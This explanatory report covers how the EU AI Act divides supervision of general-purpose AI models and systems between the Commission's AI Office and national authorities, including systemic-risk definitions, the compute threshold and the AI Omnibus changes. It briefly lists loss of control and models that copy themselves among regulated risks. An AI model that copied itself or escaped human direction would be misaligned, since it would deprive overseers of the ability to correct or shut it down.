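# How national and EU supervisors work together on systemic risks from general-purpose AI

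## The rules for general-purpose AI and the authorities that apply them

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Some rules cover AI systems, the products and services that people use, and are stricter for more dangerous uses. Others cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, alone supervises the models, through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most of the systems.

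*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, describes this as a hybrid arrangement. By contrast, national authorities enforce the EU's data protection law and must cooperate on cross-border cases. In July 2026, the AI Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) amended the AI Act and shifted power further towards the EU level by widening the AI Office's powers over AI systems.

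### Models and systems

A model is the part of an AI product that turns an input into an output. The European Commission, citing recital 97 of the AI Act, says that models are essential components of AI systems but need other parts, such as a user interface, to become systems.

A company might train a large language model, add a chat window, user accounts and some filters, and offer the result to the public as a chatbot. The chatbot is an AI system, and the company is the provider of both the model and the system. A second firm, which makes recruitment software, pays for access to the same model and builds a tool that sorts CVs and ranks applicants. This tool is also an AI system, but its provider is the second firm, which is called a downstream provider because its product contains another company's model. An employer that uses the tool to fill vacancies is a deployer.

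The company must document its model and, if the model is among the most capable, manage the risks it poses to the EU as a whole. It must also make sure that people who use the chatbot know they are dealing with AI. The recruitment firm faces heavier requirements, though not yet: CV-sorting software for recruitment is one of the examples of high-risk AI in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, alongside exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery. Supervision follows roughly the same lines. The AI Office supervises the model, and also the chatbot, because one company made both. The hiring tool falls to a national authority. (There are several exceptions to this split, mostly for sectors with supervisors of their own.)

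The Commission also applies the rules for models and the rules for systems to AI agents, which carry out actions as well as produce text. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface, so it doesn't need a separate legal category.

### What providers of models must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has basic duties, set out in their current wording on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to supply the technical documentation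 or the information for downstream providers, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Systemic risk is, in short, a risk specific to the most capable models that can spread at scale through the products that contain them. Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the text:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
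- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, along with the sources of those risks. The duty covers risks from developing the model as well as from selling or using it, so it does not begin only at release.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office "and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities", together with possible corrective measures.
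- They must protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, against cyberattack.

Only the incident duty mentions national authorities. The words "as appropriate" leave open when a provider should inform them and when a report to the AI Office is enough.

These duties are broad, and Article 55 does not specify how many tests a provider must run or how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. According to SAIG, a website on AI regulation, the European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and has assessed it as adequate. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed and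 are implementing the Code.

Under Article 55, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that it meets its duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body has written at the Commission's request. Compliance with a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity, which means supervisors start by assuming that the provider has met the duties the standard covers. The Code brings no such presumption, as the EU confirmed in the recitals of the AI Omnibus, so the AI Office can still find a signatory in breach. A provider that does not sign the Code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying, which in practice probably means more explaining.

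The AI Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve such a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that applies across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result. In making this assessment, it takes "utmost account" of the opinion of the member states' representatives on the AI Board.

### When the rules apply

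The dates matter for cooperation because the rules for models and the rules for high-risk systems do not start together.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on harmful AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models; deadline for member states to designate their authorities |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over providers of models; transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content |
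| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

For a year, providers of models had duties that nobody could enforce. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the Commission could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. The AI Office spent the year receiving information from providers and discussing with them how they assess and reduce systemic risks, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission still prefers to use these dialogues first and expects,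 if anything, to intensify them. Where they are not enough, it can now demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require measures to reduce a risk. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover. It can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. They replace their leading models quickly, so this grace period probably matters less with each new release.

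The start date for the high-risk rules has been pushed back much further. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities were late. Parliament backed the postponement, along with the rest of the AI Omnibus, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

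Until December 2027, a national authority can act if the hiring tool involves a banned practice, such as inferring the emotions of staff at work, or breaches a transparency duty that applies to it. The authority cannot enforce the high-risk requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight until that date. Even then, a tool of a type already on the market will generally be exempt from those requirements until its provider makes significant changes to its design. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The AI Office can already enforce the duties that apply to the underlying model.

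### The authorities and the bodies that advise them

The AI Office and the national market surveillance authorities take binding decisions under these rules. The AI Board, the scientific panel and the advisory forum give advice.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. Article 64 is its basis in the AI Act. Under Article 3, any reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission, so a fine on a model provider is legally a Commission decision. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. The AI Omnibus added a promise of "adequate resources" to Article 64, subject to the EU's budgetary procedure.

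Market surveillance authorities are national bodies that check AI systems once they are on the market. Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to designate at least one. Their powers come partly from the Act and partly from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can monitor systems remotely, obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose penalties. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, has this role for the AI systems those institutions use.

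A member state with several such authorities must name one as its single point of contact, which deals with the public, other member states and the EU. Italy named its cybersecurity agency, Latvia its consumer protection centre and Lithuania its communications regulator. The AI Office's counterpart in one country may therefore know network security well but hardly anything about consumer complaints, while its counterpart in another may have the opposite strengths. Marcelin found only eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list of contact points in March 2026.

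Under the European Commission's *Article 65*, each member state sends one representative to the AI Board for a three-year term, renewable once, and one of the representatives chairs it. The European Data Protection Supervisor attends as an observer. The AI Office attends without a vote, but it provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda, which gives it some influence over what the Board discusses. The Board advises and coordinates but cannot give orders to providers or authorities. Its most useful part for day-to-day cooperation may be the standing sub-group on market surveillance, where national authorities compare cases and methods.

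The scientific panel, set up under Article 68, supplies technical expertise. The Commission appointed its 60 independent experts for two years, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Each expert publishes a declaration of interests, and the AI Office must have procedures to manage conflicts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel concentrates on general-purpose AI and can send the AI Office a formal warning about a model, called a "qualified alert". The Office decides what to do about it. National authorities can also call on the experts, but their governments may then have to pay a fee, which the AI Omnibus ties to the rate that the Commission pays.

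The advisory forum, set up under Article 67, gives the Commission and the Board the views of people outside government. *The Advisory Forum* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) describes a membership balanced between industry, start-ups, smaller firms, civil society and academia. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do the three European standards organisations. The fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2026) reports 174 other members, out of more than 700 applicants, and gives 19 June 2026 as the date of the first meeting. The forum is purely advisory, and it is too large and mixed to handle confidential evidence about a particular model.

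### Why the supervisors need one another

Suppose the hiring tool ranks older applicants below younger ones with the same qualifications. A rejected applicant complains to the market surveillance authority in her country. The authority can obtain the recruitment firm's documents, data and code, and may find nothing wrong with them. The fault could be in the firm's instructions to the model, in the employer's settings or in the model itself. If it is in the model, the national authority can ask the developer for technical documentation, but only the AI Office has the power to examine and test the model itself.

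The AI Office, by contrast, can evaluate the model, and it takes complaints about the systems it supervises, such as the developer's own chatbot. But it has no such direct view of the hiring tool or the many other products that downstream providers have built on the same model. Complaints about those products go to national authorities, which will often be the first to learn that something is wrong. A single complaint to one authority may suggest only that the hiring tool is badly made, but similar complaints from several countries about different products that share a model would point to a problem with the model itself.

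The AI Act provides some links between national and EU supervisors. Under Article 75, for example, a national authority that has tried and failed to get the information it needs about a model can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office must then supply any information it considers relevant to whether a high-risk system breaks the rules within 30 days of the request. But the high-risk rules for hiring tools do not start until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether the authority in this example could use that procedure today.

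## What counts as a systemic risk, and who decides that a model poses one

If the fault in the hiring tool lies in the model, the AI Office can make the model's provider treat it as a systemic risk only if two conditions hold. The model must be classified as posing systemic risk, because only providers of such models have the four further duties in Article 55. The fault must also fit the legal definition of a systemic risk. The AI Act has a detailed procedure for classifying models but no comparable one for deciding whether a particular risk is systemic, so the provider judges this first and the AI Office may dispute it.

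### The definition in Article 3(65)

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the current definition of a systemic risk. It is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread "at scale across the value chain", from the developer through downstream providers to deployers. The AI Omnibus amended other definitions but not this one.

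High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk must be specific to these capabilities, which excludes the risks of specialised AI, such as a weather model, and harm that an ordinary model could cause just as well. For example, a customer service chatbot that invents a refund policy may cost people money, but small, cheap models make the same mistake.

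How strictly to read "specific to" is less clear. On a strict reading, a risk would stop being systemic once cheap models could produce it, even though more people could then cause the harm. The examples on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page suggest a looser reading. Some, such as disinformation and harmful bias, don't require a leading model, though others include help with weapons development and models that copy themselves. The recital also describes systemic risk as growing with a model's capabilities and reach. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties, so the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to settle the question.

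The market element excludes harm outside the EU and harm too small or local to matter to the EU market. Either reach or harm can satisfy this element, so a model that very many businesses depend on could meet it before hurting anyone. If the case rests on future harm, that harm must be reasonably foreseeable, which excludes pure speculation. Unlikely disasters can still count, because Article 3 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

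The last element excludes faults that stay in one product. If the recruitment firm told the model to prefer recent graduates, the bias affects only that firm's customers. But every hiring product built on the model could inherit a preference for younger applicants that came from the developer's training.

### How a model enters the class

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose AI model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations such as multiplications. This number, called training compute, is a rough proxy for what a model can do, but providers can estimate it before there is a model to test.

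Article 52, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate their compute before the main training run starts, because they reserve computing capacity well in advance. A notice may therefore be due long before the model is finished. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute use, including after release. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

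With its notice, a provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, so a dangerous model with good filters is still classified as posing systemic risk, though the filters may help the provider meet its duties. Those duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must then submit a new notice if the facts change substantially.

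The Act also allows the Commission to designate a model individually, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The criteria are in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy published by a firm that represents AI providers in the EU, starts with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. The remaining criteria cover test results, autonomy, access to tools, and reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. According to the European Commission, autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which matters for models that power AI agents.

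The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal. If a provider does not notify the Commission as required, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider, whose duties apply from the moment the model qualified. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. National authorities have no formal role in any of these decisions.

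Lawyers may still disagree about what the presumption proves. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads Article 51 as requiring both high-impact capabilities and a systemic risk within the meaning of Article 3(65). The Commission's guidelines classify a model as one with systemic risk as soon as it has high-impact capabilities. The provider's right to argue that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk supports the paper's view that capability and risk are separate. In practice, the disagreement is mostly about who must prove what, and the burden is currently on the provider.

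Classification already affects what the AI Office asks providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55.

### A compute example

For large language models of a common design, the European Commission gives this approximation:

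training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, often words or parts of words. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

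6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 3.6 times the threshold, so the provider must notify the Commission. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same amount of data would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. The smaller model would need about 24 trillion tokens to exceed it.

If the developer used the larger model to write some of the smaller one's training data, the compute for generating that data counts towards the smaller model's total unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes compute for text that the developer then discards. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, so 6 trillion tokens would add 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That raises the total to about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which puts the smaller model over the threshold too. Compute used to train the larger model, run safety tests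 or conduct failed experiments does not count. The Commission accepts estimates within an error margin of 30%, so an estimate this close to the threshold could put the model on the wrong side of it.

### The threshold today

The threshold is still 10²⁵ in the text in force since 27 July 2026. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September paper on governing the compute that models use when they run, also lists it as in force. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the article contains no formula for doing so. The same paper reports a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. The higher threshold would free the 400-billion-parameter model above from the presumption.

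There is a reasonable case for raising the threshold. The European Commission does not treat high-impact capabilities as a fixed level, because the most advanced models keep improving. If the threshold stays fixed, the presumption that a model has these capabilities covers more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced. Their providers can try to rebut the presumption, but the Commission then has to examine each case.

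However, a higher threshold would do nothing about capable models that fall below it. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when it responds, and *Beyond Training* finds that the AI Act's threshold takes no account of this. They can also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. The smaller model could have high-impact capabilities with fairly little training compute, and, as the example shows, the compute used to train the larger model does not count. On the Commission's current reading, the duty to notify applies only when a model reaches a compute threshold, either the main one or a lower one for modified versions of highly capable models. The Commission has to identify other models with high-impact capabilities itself, and reports from national authorities about products in use could help.

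The Commission's power to designate models as posing systemic risk also has limits. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model that generates proteins, although its training took only about 10²⁴ FLOP. The larger obstacle is probably that ESM3 must first count as a general-purpose model. The Commission's usual test for that is more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions for models that are general in some other way, but a model can be dangerous in biology without being able to do a wide range of distinct tasks.

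### The risks that signatories of the Code must assess

Once a model is in the class, its provider has to work out which systemic risks it poses. The Code of Practice names four that every signatory with such a model must assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as help for someone who wants to build a weapon.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
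- Cyber offence, which includes help with large-scale or sophisticated attacks.
- Harmful manipulation, where a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other risks. They start from possible harm to the interests in Article 3(65) and consider the model's capabilities, its tendencies, how people will use it, and what is known about similar models and past incidents. They then decide which of these risks are systemic, based on factors such as how quickly the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. They must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel. A national authority's findings would probably reach them through the Office.

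This leaves much to the provider. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for requiring measurable risk tiers without enough practical guidance on applying them. Even the scope of the named risks is uncertain. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, participants at the third meeting of the signatories' taskforce were still discussing which manipulation scenarios were realistic enough to test.

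### Other legal meanings of systemic risk

Two other EU laws use "systemic risk" for different things, and the AI Act has two other terms that are easy to confuse with it.

| Term | Where it comes from | What it applies to | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | Article 3(65), AI Act | The most capable general-purpose models | Risks specific to high-impact capabilities that affect the EU market and can spread along the value chain |
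| Systemic risk | Article 34, Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms and search engines | Illegal content; fundamental rights; public debate, elections and public security; gender-based violence, public health, minors and well-being |
| Systemic risk | Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010, on financial oversight | The financial system | Disruption that could seriously harm the real economy and the EU market |
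| System presenting a risk | Article 79, AI Act | A single AI system | Potential harm to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable |
| Serious incident | Article 3(49), AI Act | An event involving an AI system | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |

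The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess its systemic risks, even if its recommendation software is simple. The law overlaps with the AI Act when such a platform contains an AI system. The recitals of the AI Omnibus make the platform's own risk assessment the "first point of entry" for assessing that system. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, and the provider of the underlying model keeps its separate duties.

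In finance, a systemic risk is one that threatens the stability of the whole financial system. A fault in old, simple software can be systemic if enough banks depend on it. Financial supervisors may have no interest in a very capable model that hardly any financial firm uses.

The bar for a serious incident is in some ways lower than for a systemic risk. A single breach of a duty that protects fundamental rights can be enough, even if it doesn't affect the EU market. But a serious incident must already have happened, whereas a provider must deal with a systemic risk in advance. The definition of a serious incident refers only to AI systems, although Article 55 also requires providers of models to report serious incidents.

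### Three cases

The first example is a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them. The AI Office would almost certainly call this a systemic risk, because Recital 110 and the Code both include offensive cyber capabilities, weaker models would be much less useful to an attacker, and many products could make the same ability available. A national cybersecurity agency might be just as worried, but its work centres on vulnerabilities and incidents, so it may open a file on the flawed software without recording which model found the flaw. A financial supervisor would speak of systemic risk only if an attack could disrupt payments, markets or a large part of the banking sector. The model matters to a platform supervisor only if a very large platform or search engine uses it or is exposed to what it produces. There is no serious incident to report until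 an attack causes harm of the kind in Article 3(49).

The answers are different when many banks rely on one model. Suppose that most of the EU's large banks use it to screen payments for fraud, and an update makes it block legitimate payments at all of them on the same morning. A financial supervisor would see a clear systemic risk in so many banks depending on one supplier. The AI Office would find it harder to call this a systemic risk. The failure has reach and spreads along the value chain, but a less capable model could also have caused it, so it may not be specific to high-impact capabilities. Recital 110 mentions disruption of critical sectors and chain reactions, which gives the Office an argument for treating the failure as a systemic risk. The model's many business users could also help to justify designating it as a model with systemic risk, but designation would not make every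 risk from the model a systemic one.

The biased hiring tool is harder still. The national authority can examine whether it is a system presenting a risk to fundamental rights without asking whether the problem is systemic. If different products using the same model produced similar results in several countries, the AI Office would have evidence of reach, harm to fundamental rights and spread along the value chain. But it would again be difficult to link the risk to high-impact capabilities, since much simpler software can also discriminate by age. Recital 110 mentions discrimination, and the first draft of the Code listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but it is not among the four risks listed in the final version. A signatory would have to identify it through the Code's more open-ended process. If a very large professional network offered the same tool to employers, however,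 the network would clearly have to consider discrimination in its risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, whatever the model's capabilities. A financial supervisor would have no reason to call the problem systemic.

Supervisors' different vocabularies make a joint assessment harder because they affect what each supervisor records. Normally, a market surveillance authority records a product and its provider, a platform supervisor records a service, and a financial supervisor records a supplier and the banks that depend on it. Any of these records may omit the version of the underlying model, which makes it difficult to tell whether several complaints have the same cause.

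A finding of "not systemic" can also mislead another authority. The AI Office might mean that weaker models cause the same harm, while a financial supervisor might mean that the banks could absorb the loss. A national authority can't conclude from either finding that the hiring tool is safe. Supervisors would do better to tell each other which model and version was involved, what went wrong, in which products, and how many people it affected.

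## Which authority supervises which model or system

Before supervisors can share what they know about the hiring tool, they have to know which of them is responsible for it. Under the AI Act, that depends on the tool's purpose, who made the tool and who made the model inside it, so two identical products can have different supervisors.

### Exclusive competence

Exclusive competence means that only one authority may supervise a matter. If the AI Office has exclusive competence over a chatbot, a national authority cannot fine the provider for breaching the AI Act or order it to correct the breach, even if the AI Office decides to do nothing.

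This only concerns duties under the AI Act. A data protection authority can still investigate the same chatbot under data protection law, and a rejected job applicant can still sue for discrimination. (The EU treaties also speak of exclusive competence, for fields such as customs in which only the EU may make laws. In the AI Act, the phrase is about supervision.)

The Commission's sole responsibility for models dates from the original AI Act. Article 88(1) gives it exclusive competence over the duties of all providers of general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk, and makes no exceptions by sector. If a medical device contains a general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office supervises the model even though a national authority supervises the device.

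The AI Omnibus extended exclusive competence to two groups of AI systems, set out in the first paragraph of the current *Article 75*. The first group is systems based on a general-purpose model, where the same provider, or two providers in the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group), developed the model and the system. The second is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act. The second group includes systems built on another company's model and systems that contain no general-purpose model, such as a specialised program that recommends videos.

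The 2024 version of Article 75 was weaker. It gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise" a system whose provider had also developed the underlying model, but national authorities kept theirs, so both could in principle have examined the same chatbot. The old paragraph also had no provisions on corporate groups or platforms, and no exceptions.

Recital 31 of the AI Omnibus, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, justifies the change by the need for coherence, clarity and effectiveness, and by the reach and impact of these systems. For platforms, Recital 32 adds that the Commission already supervises the largest ones under the Digital Services Act and should be able to apply that law and the AI Act coherently.

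### Systems that stay with other authorities

Article 75 leaves national authorities in charge of several kinds of system, even if the model and the system come from the same company. The broadest exception covers systems related to products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. These products already have supervisors who know their safety risks.

National authorities also remain responsible for supervising AI systems in critical infrastructure. This exception covers the systems in point 2 of Annex III, which are safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A system that disconnects part of a power grid to prevent an overload would qualify, but an assistant that drafts emails for the grid company's staff would not.

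The exception for the police, border authorities and financial institutions is harder to interpret. It covers systems that any of these bodies provide, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)". But Article 74(6) is only about finance. It makes the national financial supervisor responsible for high-risk systems that regulated financial institutions provide or use in direct connection with their financial services. If the condition also applied to the police and border authorities, the exception would never cover them, so the condition probably applies only to financial institutions. The text that negotiators agreed in May 2026, attached to the Council of the European Union's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026), slightly supports this reading because it lacks the comma that the final text has before "insofar". For high-risk systems used in policing and border control,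 Article 74(8) instead assigns supervision to the national data protection authority or a body with similar independence.

The exception also depends on who provides the system. A police force that builds a tool on its own general-purpose model stays under national supervision. But if an AI lab builds an evidence-analysis tool on its own model and sells it to the police, the lab is the provider, and the exception does not apply. The AI Office then supervises the lab, and a national authority supervises the police force as a deployer.

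National authorities supervise AI systems used in the administration of justice, such as those that help judges research the law, regardless of who provides them. The relevant point of Annex III also covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but the exception that keeps supervision national does not apply to these. The AI Office therefore supervises an election tool if the tool and its underlying model come from the same group.

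The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the systems that EU institutions put on the market, put into service or use, under Article 74(9). Article 75 does not list these institutions, and Recital 31 excludes their systems.

None of the listed exceptions applies to very large platforms and search engines. If a very large online marketplace integrated a bank's credit-scoring system, the AI Office would, on a literal reading, supervise the bank as the system's provider.

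### Deployers

The AI Office's exclusive competence applies to the provider, and to a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking. Most deployers, such as employers, schools and hospitals, therefore stay under national supervision even when the AI Office supervises the system they use.

For example, if the developer's sister company sells a hiring tool with misleading instructions, the AI Office is responsible. If an employer ignores good instructions and lets the tool reject people without human oversight, a national authority is responsible once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. If the developer uses the tool to recruit its own staff, the AI Office is responsible for both the instructions and how the tool is used.

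The deployer rule has an odd result when a very large platform buys its moderation software from an outside contractor. The AI Office supervises the contractor, but because the platform is a different undertaking, a national authority would have to enforce the platform's duties as a deployer under the AI Act. The Commission, meanwhile, supervises the same platform under the Digital Services Act.

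### Who supervises what in practice

The table applies these rules to ten systems. "The lab" is a company that develops a general-purpose model. The AI Office supervises the providers of all the general-purpose models in the table, except any that an EU institution provides, so the middle column concerns only the provider of the system.

| System | Supervisor of the system's provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
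| The lab's own chatbot | AI Office | The same company made the model and the system |
| A hiring tool from the lab's sister company | AI Office | Both companies belong to the same undertaking |
| The same tool from an unrelated firm | National market surveillance authority | The model and the system come from different undertakings |
| A credit scorer that a bank builds on its own general-purpose model | National financial supervisor | Exception for financial institutions |
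| A credit scorer that the lab builds on its model and sells to a bank | AI Office | The lab is not a financial institution; the bank, as deployer, stays under its financial supervisor |
| A medical device that the lab builds on its model | National authority for medical devices | Exception for products under Annex I |
| A power grid controller that the lab builds on its model | National market surveillance authority | Exception for critical infrastructure, if the controller is a safety component |
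| A legal research tool for judges that the lab builds on its model | National authority | Exception for the administration of justice |
| A chatbot designated as a very large search engine | AI Office | Part of the platform and search engine group, whoever made the model |
| An assistant that an EU agency builds for its staff | European Data Protection Supervisor | Systems of EU institutions |

If a bank built its credit scorer on the lab's model, the financial supervisor would again be responsible. The exception would not be needed, because the bank and the lab are separate undertakings.

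The two hiring tools could have the same code, customers and faults, yet different authorities would supervise them because they have different owners. If the lab bought the unrelated firm, supervision of that firm's tool would move from a national authority to the AI Office without any change to the product. Article 75 has no rule for cases the national authority has already opened.

It can also be unclear whether two companies belong to the same "undertaking", a term Article 75 doesn't define. In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit, which can include a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls even though they are legally separate. Under that definition, a lab could not avoid the AI Office's supervision by moving its products into a subsidiary. The case is harder when a technology company owns a large minority stake in a lab and sells its own assistant based on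 the lab's model. Whether the two count as one undertaking would probably depend on how much control the stake gives the technology company.

A system's legal provider can also change while people are using it. For example, an employer might set up the lab's ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants. As Austria pointed out during the negotiations on the AI Omnibus, whoever repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use becomes its provider. The employer would then be the provider of a hiring tool that contains another company's model, and a national authority would supervise that tool. The AI Office would still supervise the chatbot that the lab sells to everyone else.

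If the unrelated recruitment firm retrains the lab's model heavily enough, supervision of the firm's tool would apparently pass to the AI Office. Under the Commission's guidelines, the firm would count as the provider of the modified model, so it would have developed both the model and the tool. This is probably rare, because most firms only adjust a model lightly.

### What member states asked for and got

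The exceptions came from about six months of negotiation. The first draft, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025), proposed exclusive competence over both groups of systems. The article excepted only products under Annex I, and the draft did not leave outside deployers to national authorities. The Commission published no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no policy options to compare.

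The member states negotiate such laws in the Council of the European Union, where Cyprus held the presidency and wrote the compromise drafts. Its second draft, from February 2026, already included the exception for critical infrastructure, the rule on undertakings and a limit on which deployers the AI Office would supervise. According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, the first draft would have required the Office to open proceedings when it had a reasonable suspicion, while the second only allowed it to do so.

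Twenty-one governments commented on the second draft, and the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects their responses. These ranged from no objection to the main paragraph (Spain) to doubts about whether it was lawful (Estonia). The next table compares some of their requests with the final text. A match does not prove that a government caused the change, because others may have wanted the same thing.

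| Government | Request | Result in Article 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Leave credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance with financial supervisors | Mostly granted, for systems that financial institutions provide |
| Netherlands | Protect national powers over public benefits, policing, migration, justice and elections | Granted for justice; for police and border authorities, only for systems they provide; not for benefits or elections |
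| Austria | Leave banned practices to national authorities | Not granted |
| Estonia | Limit the AI Office to cross-border cases | Not granted |
| Ireland | Let the AI Office act on platforms only if the authority in the home country has not | Not granted |
| Poland | Involve national authorities when the AI Office needs access to public-sector systems | Granted; the relevant market surveillance authority must assist |
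| Slovakia | Let national authorities raise concerns on their own initiative | Granted, through a formal request to the AI Office |
| Czechia and Italy | Clarify what "undertaking" means | No definition |
| Sweden | Allow authorities to refuse requests for help that would disrupt their own work | No such right |

Austria also wanted a firmer duty to consult. The draft said that the AI Office "may" consult national authorities, and the final text says that it "shall", though only "where appropriate". The Office must also notify the competent national authority before it restricts a system on that country's market or withdraws it, but the authority cannot veto the decision.

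Soon after these comments, the Council of the European Union's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 5 March, added a recital with exceptions under which national authorities should stay responsible, notably where a sector has its own supervision. It also stated that deployers outside the provider's undertaking should remain under national supervision. The Council adopted its negotiating position eight days later.

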